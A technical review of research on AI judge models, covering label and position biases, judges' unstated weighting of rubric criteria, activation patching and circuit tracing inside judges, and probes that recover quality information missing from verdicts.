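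Missing data may have inflated the worst results too. When Feuer and colleagues couldn't extract a score from the judge's output, they recorded it as "no preference". They did this for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1's scores, depending on the set-up, but for less than 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's, so the 26.2% for GPT-4o mini is easier to trust.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the problem of shifting weights by using cases in which the rubric can't determine a winner. In each pair, each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the rubric didn't say which criterion mattered more. For example, one answer might be complete but too long, and the other short but incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 such pairs in both orders and picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the assumption it needed to choose between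 the criteria.

GPT-6.1 Sol had mostly scored the answers accurately. Its scores showed a conflict in all 400 cases and exactly matched the verified scores in 153 of the 176 cases where it picked a winner. Its explanations were often accurate about the content but left out what had decided the verdict. When Pan and colleagues told it to declare a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it never picked a winner in these cases. They also changed the output format, so the rule may not account for the whole effect.

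The weaker judges followed a hidden rule more clearly. Six open models, run without reasoning, were given the criterion results directly and explicitly told not to decide by majority. They still picked winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one that won on more criteria.

A detailed explanation is weak evidence of what determined a verdict, because it can describe the text correctly and still omit the deciding factor, such as a label or an unstated weighting of the criteria. It does show that the judge could extract the details it mentions.

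### Close calls

If a verdict changes when a label is moved, the label affects the judge, but the judge may still be using the content. Suppose a judge rates the content of the first answer q points above the second, and a favourable label adds b points. The difference between the two scores is q + b when the first answer has the label and q − b when the second has it. The verdict flips only if these have opposite signs, which happens when the content gap is smaller than b, whichever answer has the better content.

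Suppose the label adds half a point to an answer's score. If the score gaps due to content are spread evenly between −5 and 5, swapping the labels flips 10% of verdicts. If they are spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, the same judge flips on 83%. So the shift rate depends on both the judge and how close the answers are. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't break their results down by the size of the gap, so a 30-point shift could come from a strong bias or from many close pairs. Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points are harder to explain by close pairs, because the date label would have had to outweigh every difference the model detected in most pairs.

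In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide direct evidence that irrelevant details mostly affect close calls. In October 2026, they tested seven ordinary judges and eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. With two tests excluded, irrelevant details flipped 30% of the verdicts that the decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

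The two exceptions, which flipped even confident verdicts, were rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding a fake citation to it. The emotional rewrite lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But these changes weren't necessarily irrelevant, because the rewrite may also have made the answer less clear, and a judge can have good reason to distrust an invented citation.

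The five ordinary judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better than the 2024 models on some cues. By the study's standard, a claim that most people preferred one answer, or that a famous model had written it, no longer biased any of them, but emotional tone and citations still did. The large label effects found in older judges therefore may not hold for newer ones, though Lukassen and colleagues didn't test labels for date or education.

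Their design also fixes several weaknesses of the earlier studies. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed on a plain repeat, then subtracted that share from the share that changed with the added detail. They also used a neutral note, which said that an answer's author was a software engineer, to measure the effect of adding any note at all. In the decision models, notes about identities such as "refugee" changed no more verdicts than this neutral one.

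They also tested the same detail on the better answer and on the worse one. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. In both cases, the models were avoiding the answer with the citation. Testing citations only on the worse answers would have suggested that they made the models more accurate.

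Researchers could combine these controls with inserted errors to test whether a judge ignores content or only lets a label settle close calls. They would start with two identical answers and add one error, then several, to one copy. At each step, they would put the label on the intact copy, the damaged copy or neither, and include neutral labels and plain repeats. If the judge ignores content, the labelled answer should win equally often however many errors it contains. If the label only settles close calls, its influence should disappear as errors are added. The number of errors needed to remove that influence also measures the label's strength. Knowing that a "written in 2025" label can outweigh one factual error but not two is more useful than knowing that it shifts 30% of verdicts on some set of pairs.

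Researchers could test the stated reasons in a similar way. If the stated reason an answer won is that it included a worked example, researchers could remove the example and run the judge again. They could then compare the effect with that of removing a passage of similar length that isn't mentioned in the explanation. If removing the example affects the verdict no more than removing the other passage, there is little reason to believe the explanation.

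## Tracing how a verdict is computed inside the model

If a judge gives the same score after someone adds an error, the score doesn't show why. The model may not have registered the error, or it may have registered it without lowering the score, as some judges did in tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues. Researchers with access to the model's activations can try to find where the information was lost.

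Researchers can also look for a template circuit, a small set of components that would produce a verdict from the prompt's format and stock phrasing without using the substance of the judged text. Nobody appears to have isolated one in a judge. Two studies from 2026 traced how judges turn a text into a rating, but neither study's design could have revealed a template circuit.

### What a template circuit would predict

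A judge's prompt combines the text being judged with fixed parts, such as the instructions and the labels "Article:", "Summary:" and "Rating:". If a template circuit determined the verdict, replacing the activations at the labels or stock phrases would change the verdict, but replacing those at the substantive words, such as a name or a date in the summary, would not.

The position of a label matters when interpreting this test, because a language model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. "Rating:" comes after the summary, so its activations may hold a lot of information about the summary.

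In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then check its own answers. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The activations at the line break after an answer predicted whether the model would reject it. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, patching the activations at the line break was enough to restore error detection. A line break has no content of its own, so someone who knew only that it affected the verdict might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the answer.

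Labels that come before the judged text avoid this problem. The activations at "Summary:" can't contain anything about the summary that follows. If the article stays the same, any effect of replacing those activations must come from the template.

### Patching step by step

Each layer of a language model has two kinds of components. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. A researcher can patch either kind at any layer and token.

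*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes patching as three runs. To apply it to a judge, a researcher has the judge rate an accurate summary (the clean run), then a copy with one error (the corrupted run). In the patched run, the judge rates the faulty copy again, but the researcher replaces the activations at one place in the model with those from the clean run.

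The result is often an expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If a judge gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, its expected rating is 4.5. The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean rating is 4.5, the corrupted rating is 2.5 and the patched rating is 4.1, the effect is (4.1 − 2.5) / (4.5 − 2.5) = 0.8, so the patch reversed 80% of the drop caused by the error. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a negative effect means it lowered the rating further. Effects at different places can add up to more than 1, because the same information may pass through several of them on its way to the output.

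The calculation works only if the error changed the rating noticeably. If the clean rating were 4.50 and the corrupted rating 4.48, a change of 0.02 for any reason would look like a complete recovery. If the judge missed the error entirely, the formula would divide zero by zero.

The usual patching procedure compares two summaries under the same template, so it can't test for a template circuit. A judge that relies entirely on its template gives both summaries the same rating, leaving no difference for patching to restore. Patching the labels before the error also has no effect in any judge, because their activations are identical in both runs. Finding a template circuit requires pairs of prompts with different templates.

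### How two judges process an error they notice

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) used patching on two small open judges from 2024, Themis (a version of Llama 3 8B) and Prometheus (a version of Mistral 7B). GPT-4o inserted one error into each news summary, and the judges rated the summaries with and without the error from 1 to 5.

There were eight types of error. Four affected the language: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, and words or sentences in the wrong order. The other four affected accuracy: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a reference to the wrong person or thing, and a negation or antonym that reversed the meaning. Vasava and Jiang made three draws of 200 pairs for each type. They also inspected about 20 pairs of each type, and for most types, 19 or 20 had the intended error in the recorded place.

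In Themis, which has 32 layers, the information took roughly this route:

- In layers 0 to 5, patching the feed-forward blocks at the changed word had the most effect.
- In layers 13 to 15, patching attention at the prompt's final token had a clear effect, which suggests that attention was carrying information about the error to the place where the model produces its rating.
- From about layer 17 onwards, the feed-forward blocks at the final token had increasingly large effects.
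- Around layer 26, the rating became readable from the activations.

Prometheus computed its rating in a similar way, but attention at the final token mattered over a wider range of layers, from 14 to 30. Its rating became readable at layer 25. For each judge, the layer at which the rating became readable was the same for all eight types of error and for summaries of BBC articles.

Vasava and Jiang describe layers 25 and 26 as the point where the judges commit to a rating. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see what the model would output if it stopped there. A rating can be largely settled before this method can read it. In tests on 41 judges, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that patching could first flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, before the verdict could be read. In a 32-layer model,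 that would be around layer 18 or 19.

The effect in the earliest layers also does not show that the judge recognised the new word as an error. Patching the changed word there more or less restores the original word, so any judge whose rating responded to the edit would show this effect.

Recognising a wrong name requires comparing the summary with the article. Vasava and Jiang think that attention in the middle layers makes this comparison for names and numbers. However, they patched the output of attention, which doesn't show which earlier words the information came from. A more direct test would make the same change in the article, so that the summary is accurate again. The rating should recover if the judge compares the two texts, but not if it reacts only to an unlikely name.

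The researchers also switched off each judge's 1,024 attention heads one at a time. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30.2% of the heads whose removal had a notable effect, compared with the 6.25% expected if such heads were spread evenly across layers. The other 70% or so were outside this narrow band, so the band is only part of the mechanism, although Vasava and Jiang say that it implements the verdict.

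### What judge training added

Some of this route might exist in any language model. To check, Vasava and Jiang repeated the tests on the original Llama 3 8B, before it was trained as a judge. It had the same band of attention around layer 13, and its rating became readable at layer 28, two layers later than in Themis.

The original model and Themis differed mainly in the feed-forward blocks at the final token. Before layer 15, the blocks' average effect was 0.056 in the original model and 0.010 in Themis. From layer 15 onwards, it was 0.131 in the original and 0.151 in Themis. (The paper gives 0.125 for Themis in this comparison, but that is its figure for swapped names alone.) Training as a judge therefore seems to have adjusted an existing route.

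This makes it harder to describe the route as a mechanism for evaluation. It may be how the model brings any relevant information to the place where it answers. The original model was also a less sensitive judge, changing its rating on only about 39% of pairs. Vasava and Jiang didn't run the same control for Prometheus, so they can't say what training changed in that model.

### The errors that the study left out

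Vasava and Jiang analyzed only pairs whose rating changed. For the patches around the changed word, the expected rating had to shift by at least 0.05 in either direction, so a pair could qualify even if the error raised the rating. About 25% to 40% of pairs with language errors qualified, as did 50% to 70% of pairs with accuracy errors.

The formula requires some filter of this kind, but the filter means the study can only show how judges process errors they notice, not what happens when they ignore one. Vasava and Jiang acknowledge this limitation, yet they also conclude that judges use a structured process "rather than an ad-hoc rating-generation shortcut". Their data can't rule out such a shortcut, because the study would have found the same thing if a judge responded to a third of spelling errors through the route they describe and rated the other summaries from the template alone.

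### Judge circuits and the shared evaluator

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for whole circuits in five open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks:

- how grammatical a sentence is (from a dataset called CoLA)
- how well a hypothesis follows from a premise (MultiNLI)
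- how similar two sentences are (STS-B)
- how helpful a response is (RewardBench)
- how positive a customer review is (Yelp)

Only the RewardBench task closely resembles the usual work of an AI judge.

A circuit consists of connections between components, and patching each connection separately would take too long. The grammar task in Gemma 3 12B alone had about 1.46 million candidate connections. Feldhus and colleagues instead estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in its activations between the clean and corrupted runs by the rating's sensitivity to a small change in those activations. They could calculate this for every connection at once.

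They then tested the estimates by restoring the highest-ranked connections in the corrupted run to their clean values and measuring how much of the rating gap returned. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the gap. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of it. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama 3.1 8B on MultiNLI and Yelp, where it was slow or partial.

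A small circuit can recover the verdict without explaining how the model reached it. The restored values come from a run in which the whole model had already processed the clean text, so a few connections near the output can pass along a verdict the model has already reached. On RewardBench, five connections were enough to recover the verdict in Gemma 3 27B, and Feldhus and colleagues place the important connections deep in the network.

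The two prompts in each pair also had the same template and number of tokens, so the circuits had to reflect differences in the judged text, though these could include surface features such as tone. Feldhus and colleagues present this as a strength because it ensures they are tracing the response to content. It also means they couldn't have found a circuit that responds to the template.

Feldhus and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a judge's verdict can depend on the answer format requested. Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced one circuit for the rating and another for the yes-or-no answer. They call the part shared by both circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit the task formatters. On the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, 3 of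 the 17 attention heads they analysed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the yes-or-no circuit.

One proposal is that a shared evaluator forms a stable judgment and formatters turn it into a number or a word, sometimes badly. If so, a judge could evaluate the content properly and still give an inconsistent verdict.

### Removing the shared evaluator

A component that appears in every judging circuit might do something more general, such as recalling facts. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by setting the outputs of the evaluator's components to zero and giving the models knowledge questions. As a control, they repeated the test three times with the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kinds. The table shows accuracy (%) on questions about clinical knowledge.

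| Model | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |

Removing the evaluator from Qwen2.5 7B caused a 30-point loss, but removing ten random components almost always caused a larger one, so the loss is not evidence that the evaluator mainly stores knowledge. In Gemma 3 12B, the evaluator clearly matters for knowledge as well as judging. Removing its three attention heads lowered accuracy to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect.

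The result for Gemma 3 27B is less informative, because neither removal had much effect. When the task was instead to complete factual statements, removing the evaluator lowered Gemma's accuracy from 59% to 46%, while removing random components raised it slightly, to 62%. Its evaluator therefore isn't separate from factual knowledge either.

To show that judging depends on the evaluator, Feldhus and colleagues replaced the evaluator's connections one after another with values from the corrupted run. Judging eventually collapsed on every rating task they tested. This evidence is weaker than that from the knowledge tests, because they had selected the connections for their estimated effect on the rating and describe no random control for this test. Random removals damaged knowledge so much in the smaller models that they might have made judging collapse too.

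### Moving a verdict between formats

If the evaluator's judgment doesn't depend on the output format, it should be possible to move that judgment from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues saved the evaluator's activations from a prompt that had earned a high rating. They then inserted them into the evaluator's run on a prompt that asked for a label and would normally have produced a negative one, such as "No". The table shows the percentage of prompt pairs in which the verdict became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

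| Model | Similarity | Grammar | Helpfulness | Entailment | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100* | 100 | 99 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 | 92* | 41 | 4 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 | 15 | 8* | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 | 0 | 5* | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 25* | 22* | 4 | 0 |

The transfer worked very well in Qwen2.5 7B. In the other four models it usually failed, and in 16 of the 24 combinations fewer than half of the verdicts changed. In all but two combinations, transfers in the opposite direction, from a label to a rating, raised the rating to 4 or 5 in less than 7% of pairs.

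Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They suggest that the signal on the entailment task is divided among three labels. This division can't explain why the transfer also failed on yes-or-no tasks, such as grammar and reviews in Gemma 3 27B. For the helpfulness and review tasks, they suggest that formatters become more selective in larger models.

The failures could also mean that the evaluator's activations depend on the format. Feldhus and colleagues think another experiment counts against this. They averaged the difference in activations between highly rated and poorly rated texts on one task, then added this difference to the model's activations on another task. Adding the difference calculated from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5 7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In a control on Gemma 3 12B, random changes of the same size lowered ratings in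 all 20 runs, so the direction of the change mattered.

This is good evidence that different rating tasks share a signal. But when the researchers added the difference from a yes-or-no task to a rating task, ratings didn't reliably rise. Qwen2.5 7B's average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. The evidence for a format-independent judgment is therefore strong in one small model and mixed in the others.

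### Whether the prompt's labels matter

In one experiment, Feldhus and colleagues changed the template to test whether their circuits depended on its wording. They used Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on three tasks, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of connections in either circuit that appeared in both. Circuits from two halves of the same data typically overlapped by 65% to 80%, and random sets of connections by at most 5%.

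When the researchers reworded the instruction for the similarity task in Qwen2.5 7B, the resulting circuit overlapped 66.5% with the original. When they also renamed the prompt's field labels and rephrased the question, the overlap fell to 42.4%. In the grammar task, for example, they changed the label "Sentence:" to "Input:". Across the six combinations of model and task, these additional changes lowered the overlap by 5 to 24 points.

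The labels therefore seem to affect how information travels through the model, although some of the drop may come from the rephrased question. This is far from enough to show a template circuit, because a model could process differently labelled prompts by different routes and still base its verdict on the text. To connect the labels to the verdict, researchers would have to measure how much changing the labels changes the ratings, and then patch the labels' activations.

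### Shortcuts that researchers have traced

Patching can identify a shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, while training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the reviews, but swapping in the misleading name lowered accuracy on test reviews by an average of 33 points.

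Eshuijs and colleagues then compared runs with a planted name to runs with a neutral name. A few attention heads in the late layers responded to the planted name and pushed the model towards the associated label. To test this circuit, they kept a neutral name in the review but patched in the circuit's activations from a run with the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. Disabling the heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and barely affected reviews with their original names.

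This study is a useful example for work on judges because the researchers knew what the shortcut was before they looked for it. But GPT-2 was classifying sentiment, and the shortcut was a word in the review, so the result isn't evidence of a template circuit in a judge.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, used something like a shortcut to check solutions to simple addition problems. The models relied heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, which check whether the numbers in a solution match. Comparing digits is enough to find the error in a solution that contains "5 + 8 = 13" but ends with Jane having 16 apples. If the solution contains "5 + 8 = 16" and ends with her having 16 apples, the numbers match, so finding the error requires doing the sum.

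The models did most of their arithmetic in later layers than their checking, so the result wasn't fully available when they needed it. Adding activations from later layers to earlier ones improved error detection considerably. These models used the content of the solution, but only part of what mattered. A template circuit would ignore even the matching digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues also traced only errors that the models had detected, so their study has the same gap as Vasava and Jiang's.

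### Different methods find different circuits

A circuit also depends on how researchers extract it. Sheng and Fu (2026) demonstrated this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using models trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They listed the ten most important attention heads in a normal model and in one where 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between the lists was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

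But many heads had equal scores. The selection rule took tied heads in the order the software listed them, so it tended to pick the same heads for both models for no meaningful reason. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. They recommend that every circuit study state its extraction rule, its cutoff, how it breaks ties and the overlap expected by chance.

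Feldhus and colleagues checked their circuits with two other methods. A close variant of their method found circuits that shared an average of 42% of their connections with the originals, compared with less than 6% by chance. A method that tests connections one at a time found circuits that shared only 2% to 5%, which was still above chance. That comparison used ten pairs of prompts. The circuits overlapped more in their components than in their connections, so the claim that judging relies on the middle and late layers is safer than any list of specific connections.

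A single extracted circuit can't show whether the model relies on the template to reach its verdict. A circuit that leaves out the format labels may be one of several that can produce the same verdict.

### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to trace errors that a judge misses, starting with those that people agree are serious but that don't lower the judge's rating over repeated runs. Because the clean and corrupted texts get the same rating, researchers would need another source of activations to patch in.

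One option is to show the judge the same faulty summary with an instruction that makes it notice the error, such as a request to check every date. Suppose the rating is 4.5 with the ordinary instruction and 2.5 with the specific one. There is now a gap to explain, although the summary is identical in both runs. The researchers could patch activations from the run that caught the error into the run that missed it:

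- If patching the wrong date in an early layer lowers the rating, the rest of the model can use the information, and the judge had failed to register the error.
- If patching the date does nothing but patching the final token in a middle layer lowers the rating, the information was probably lost on the way there.
- If only patches in the last layers work, the judge may have had the information but failed to turn it into a lower rating.

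A neutral instruction of the same length would show how much the rating moves when the instruction changes for no relevant reason.

Testing for a template circuit would require changing the template and the summary separately. Pairing an accurate and a faulty summary with each of two sets of labels gives four prompts. If both summaries get 4.5 with one set of labels and 3.5 with the other, the verdict depends on the template and not on the error. Patching the labels that precede the summary should then move the rating by about a point, while patching the summary's words should not change it. If the faulty summary scores lower with both sets of labels, the judge is using the content, even if the labels also shift its ratings.

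Testing the method first on a judge with a known template circuit would help. Researchers could create one by training a judge on examples in which a stock phrase predicts the rating, much as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names. If patching failed to find the planted circuit, its failure to find one in an ordinary judge would be weak evidence that none exists.

Even with this check, finding no effect at individual words wouldn't prove that a judge ignores them. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) used patching to repair mistakes that models made after harmless changes in wording. Patching repaired 71.7% of the failures in Llama 3 8B, 5% in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5 7B, probably because the relevant information was spread over more of the network in Mistral and Qwen. Patching every word of the summary at every layer would avoid this problem, but it amounts to giving the judge a different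 summary, which an ordinary test with inserted errors already does. Patching is therefore useful mainly for finding how the content affects the verdict, once a behavioural test has shown that it does.

A missed error might also leave a trace in the model's activations that doesn't affect the verdict. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found activations that indicated when a model's reasoning had gone wrong, but changing them didn't correct the reasoning.

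## Reading unexpressed judgments from a model's activations

If a judge's activations contain information about a fault in an answer that its verdict doesn't reflect, researchers might be able to recover that information without retraining the judge. To test this, they train probes on the activations and compare the probes' predictions with the judge's verdicts.

### Probes that do better than the verdict

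*Opening LLM Judges*, by Mukherjee and Sitaram of Microsoft Research (September 2026), is the largest study of this kind. It covers 14 datasets and 64 open models: 50 judges, 5 larger judges and 9 reward models. The 50 judges are mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 of the judges.

The main result comes from LLMBar's adversarial items, pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The median judge scored 89% on the easy items. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on each judge's activations, using the human labels for some of the items. On the remaining items, the probes matched 84.6% of the labels.

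However, a rule that always prefers the shorter answer matches 79.9% of the same labels, so a probe that learned only length would score almost as well. To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a subset of items with balanced lengths, the probes scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%.

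Removing the surface features therefore eliminated almost half of the probes' lead over guessing. The remaining lead is good evidence that the activations contain information about quality that is missing from the verdicts, although some of it could come from unmeasured surface features, such as a confident tone.

### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims:

- Researchers can decode human preferences from the activations.
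- The activations influence the verdict.
- The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

Their probes support the first claim and their edits to the activations support the second. They say explicitly that they haven't shown the third.

A reward model shows how the first two claims can be true and the third false. Its score is a weighted sum of its final activations, r = w · h. Suppose h contains two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and their weights in w are 1 and 0. A probe can read correctness perfectly, and changing the activations can change the score, but correctness has no effect on the score because its weight is zero.

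Real reward models also contain information that they may not use. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on reward models' activations to detect six qualities, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, the classifiers averaged 77.9% and 79.6% for two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 75.2% for the ordinary chat version, which doesn't produce rewards. Decoding a quality from a reward model's activations is therefore weak evidence of what the model rewards.

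In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models use the information a probe reads. While the model judged pairs from MT-Bench, they removed the direction their probe relied on from the activations of the prompt's last token at every layer. In five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, performance changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat this as evidence that the judges weren't using the direction. It isn't conclusive, since the same information may lie along several directions, and removing one would leave the others available.

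### Position and length inside the judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram had more success tracing the judges' biases. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so these heads aren't specific to one set of questions.

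They found a set of directions for length in each judge's activations and removed it. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. But agreement with human labels didn't improve. It should have improved at least somewhat if length bias had merely kept a good judgment from affecting the verdict.

Patching in activations from runs with the two answers swapped could change these judges' verdicts a little over halfway through the layers, but the logit lens didn't reveal the median judge's verdict until 91% of the way through. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

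This doesn't show what the verdict depends on, because a judge that always picks the longer answer will change its choice from A to B when the answers swap places, just as a judge that carefully compares them will. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between how early a judge's verdict could be changed and how much its probe improved on its verdicts.

Activations can also reveal that a verdict is unstable. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes on activations from just before a judge's first verdict to predict whether it would choose a different answer if the order of the answers changed. The labels came from the judge's own behaviour, so the probes didn't need human labels.

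The reported scores are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On JudgeBench, the four small judges' probes scored between 0.62 and 0.85, beating a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its first choice, its output scores and the answers' lengths by 0.06 to 0.11. Without retraining, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench. The activations may only indicate that a comparison is difficult, but that would still be useful information missing from the verdict.

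### Where probing helps

To predict when a probe will outperform the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram proposed measuring how accurately length alone predicts the human labels. The table shows the average results (%) for the 50 judges. The probe here is a smaller one that uses only the logit lens readings at each layer.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
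| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 |

The better length predicted the labels, the more the probe improved on a verdict from a single answer order (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone is right at least 75% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first two benchmarks. On the other six, the probe averaged 65.9%, only slightly better than the 64.4% from running the judge twice, once in each answer order, and averaging its verdicts.

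The correlation arises partly because a probe trained on a benchmark's labels can learn any relationship between those labels and length, so it will do well where that relationship is strong. On RewardBench 2, surface features alone predicted 98% of the labels. With those features removed, the probe did only 8.6 points better than one trained on shuffled labels. The length test is therefore a good guide to where a trained probe will beat the verdict, but a weaker guide to where a judge has unexpressed knowledge.

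Probing didn't help on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The answers were in Indian languages, and each task had 80 human scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted that probing wouldn't help, because position and length can't bias a comparison when there is only one answer.

But the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human scores on either task (−0.006 and 0.013), so a probe had room to improve on them. The probes' correlations were also close to zero (0.017 and −0.053). The judges' activations may not have contained information about the quality of these answers, or 80 examples may have been too few to train a useful probe. The result doesn't show that the judges' scores already reflected all the information about quality in their activations.

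Probes did help on another rubric task. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They trained probes on 1,280 expert ratings per criterion and tested them on the other 320. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the expert ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For Gemma, the probes raised alpha from 0.50 to 0.68 on coherence and from 0.48 to 0.54 on relevance, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.56 on consistency with the source.

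The largest change was on fluency, where Gemma's alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56. This doesn't necessarily mean Gemma had misjudged the summaries. The rubric included formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lowercase. If Gemma deducted the same amount from every score for this, alpha would fall even if it ranked the summaries correctly. A probe trained on the experts' ratings could learn to undo the deduction.

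The probes may also have learned to recognise the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, because the training and test sets included the same systems and articles. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also looked up existing descriptions of the features that Gemma's probes used and found that the descriptions mentioned numbers and code rather than qualities such as coherence.

### Using recovered judgments as training labels

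If a probe agrees with people more often than the judge does, its predictions might make better preference labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by taking labels for the same pairs of answers from three sources: a judge's verdicts, a probe's predictions and human labels. They then trained small models on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

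On LLMBar's adversarial items, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the judge's verdicts agreed with human preferences on 46.3% of test pairs. The same model scored 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same three sets of labels scored 62.5%, 77.5% and 86.3%, respectively. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels raised scores by at most about three points.

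On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer scores about as well as the models trained on the probe's labels, so the apparent large recovery of lost information could reflect a preference for short answers. The probe was trained on human labels that favour short answers, and its own labels could have passed that preference on to the models. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't train a model on labels that always marked the shorter answer as better. If such a model had also scored about 78%, the experiment would have provided no evidence that the probe's labels conveyed anything more than length.

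### Whether the labels taught the probe

A trained probe can succeed because of what it learned from its labels, even if neither the probe nor the judge has evaluated the content of the answers. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the shorter answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. The judge is right 20% of the time, so a probe that learns to reverse the judge's verdicts is right 80% of the time.

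Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because a probe that has learned to reverse the verdict also needs real labels to succeed. Using a small probe limits how much it can learn, but even the smallest probe can still reverse a verdict. A judge can also learn a great deal from labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram gave each method the same 256 human labels, the original verdicts averaged 55.0%, the probes 63.4% and lightly fine-tuned judges 72.4%.

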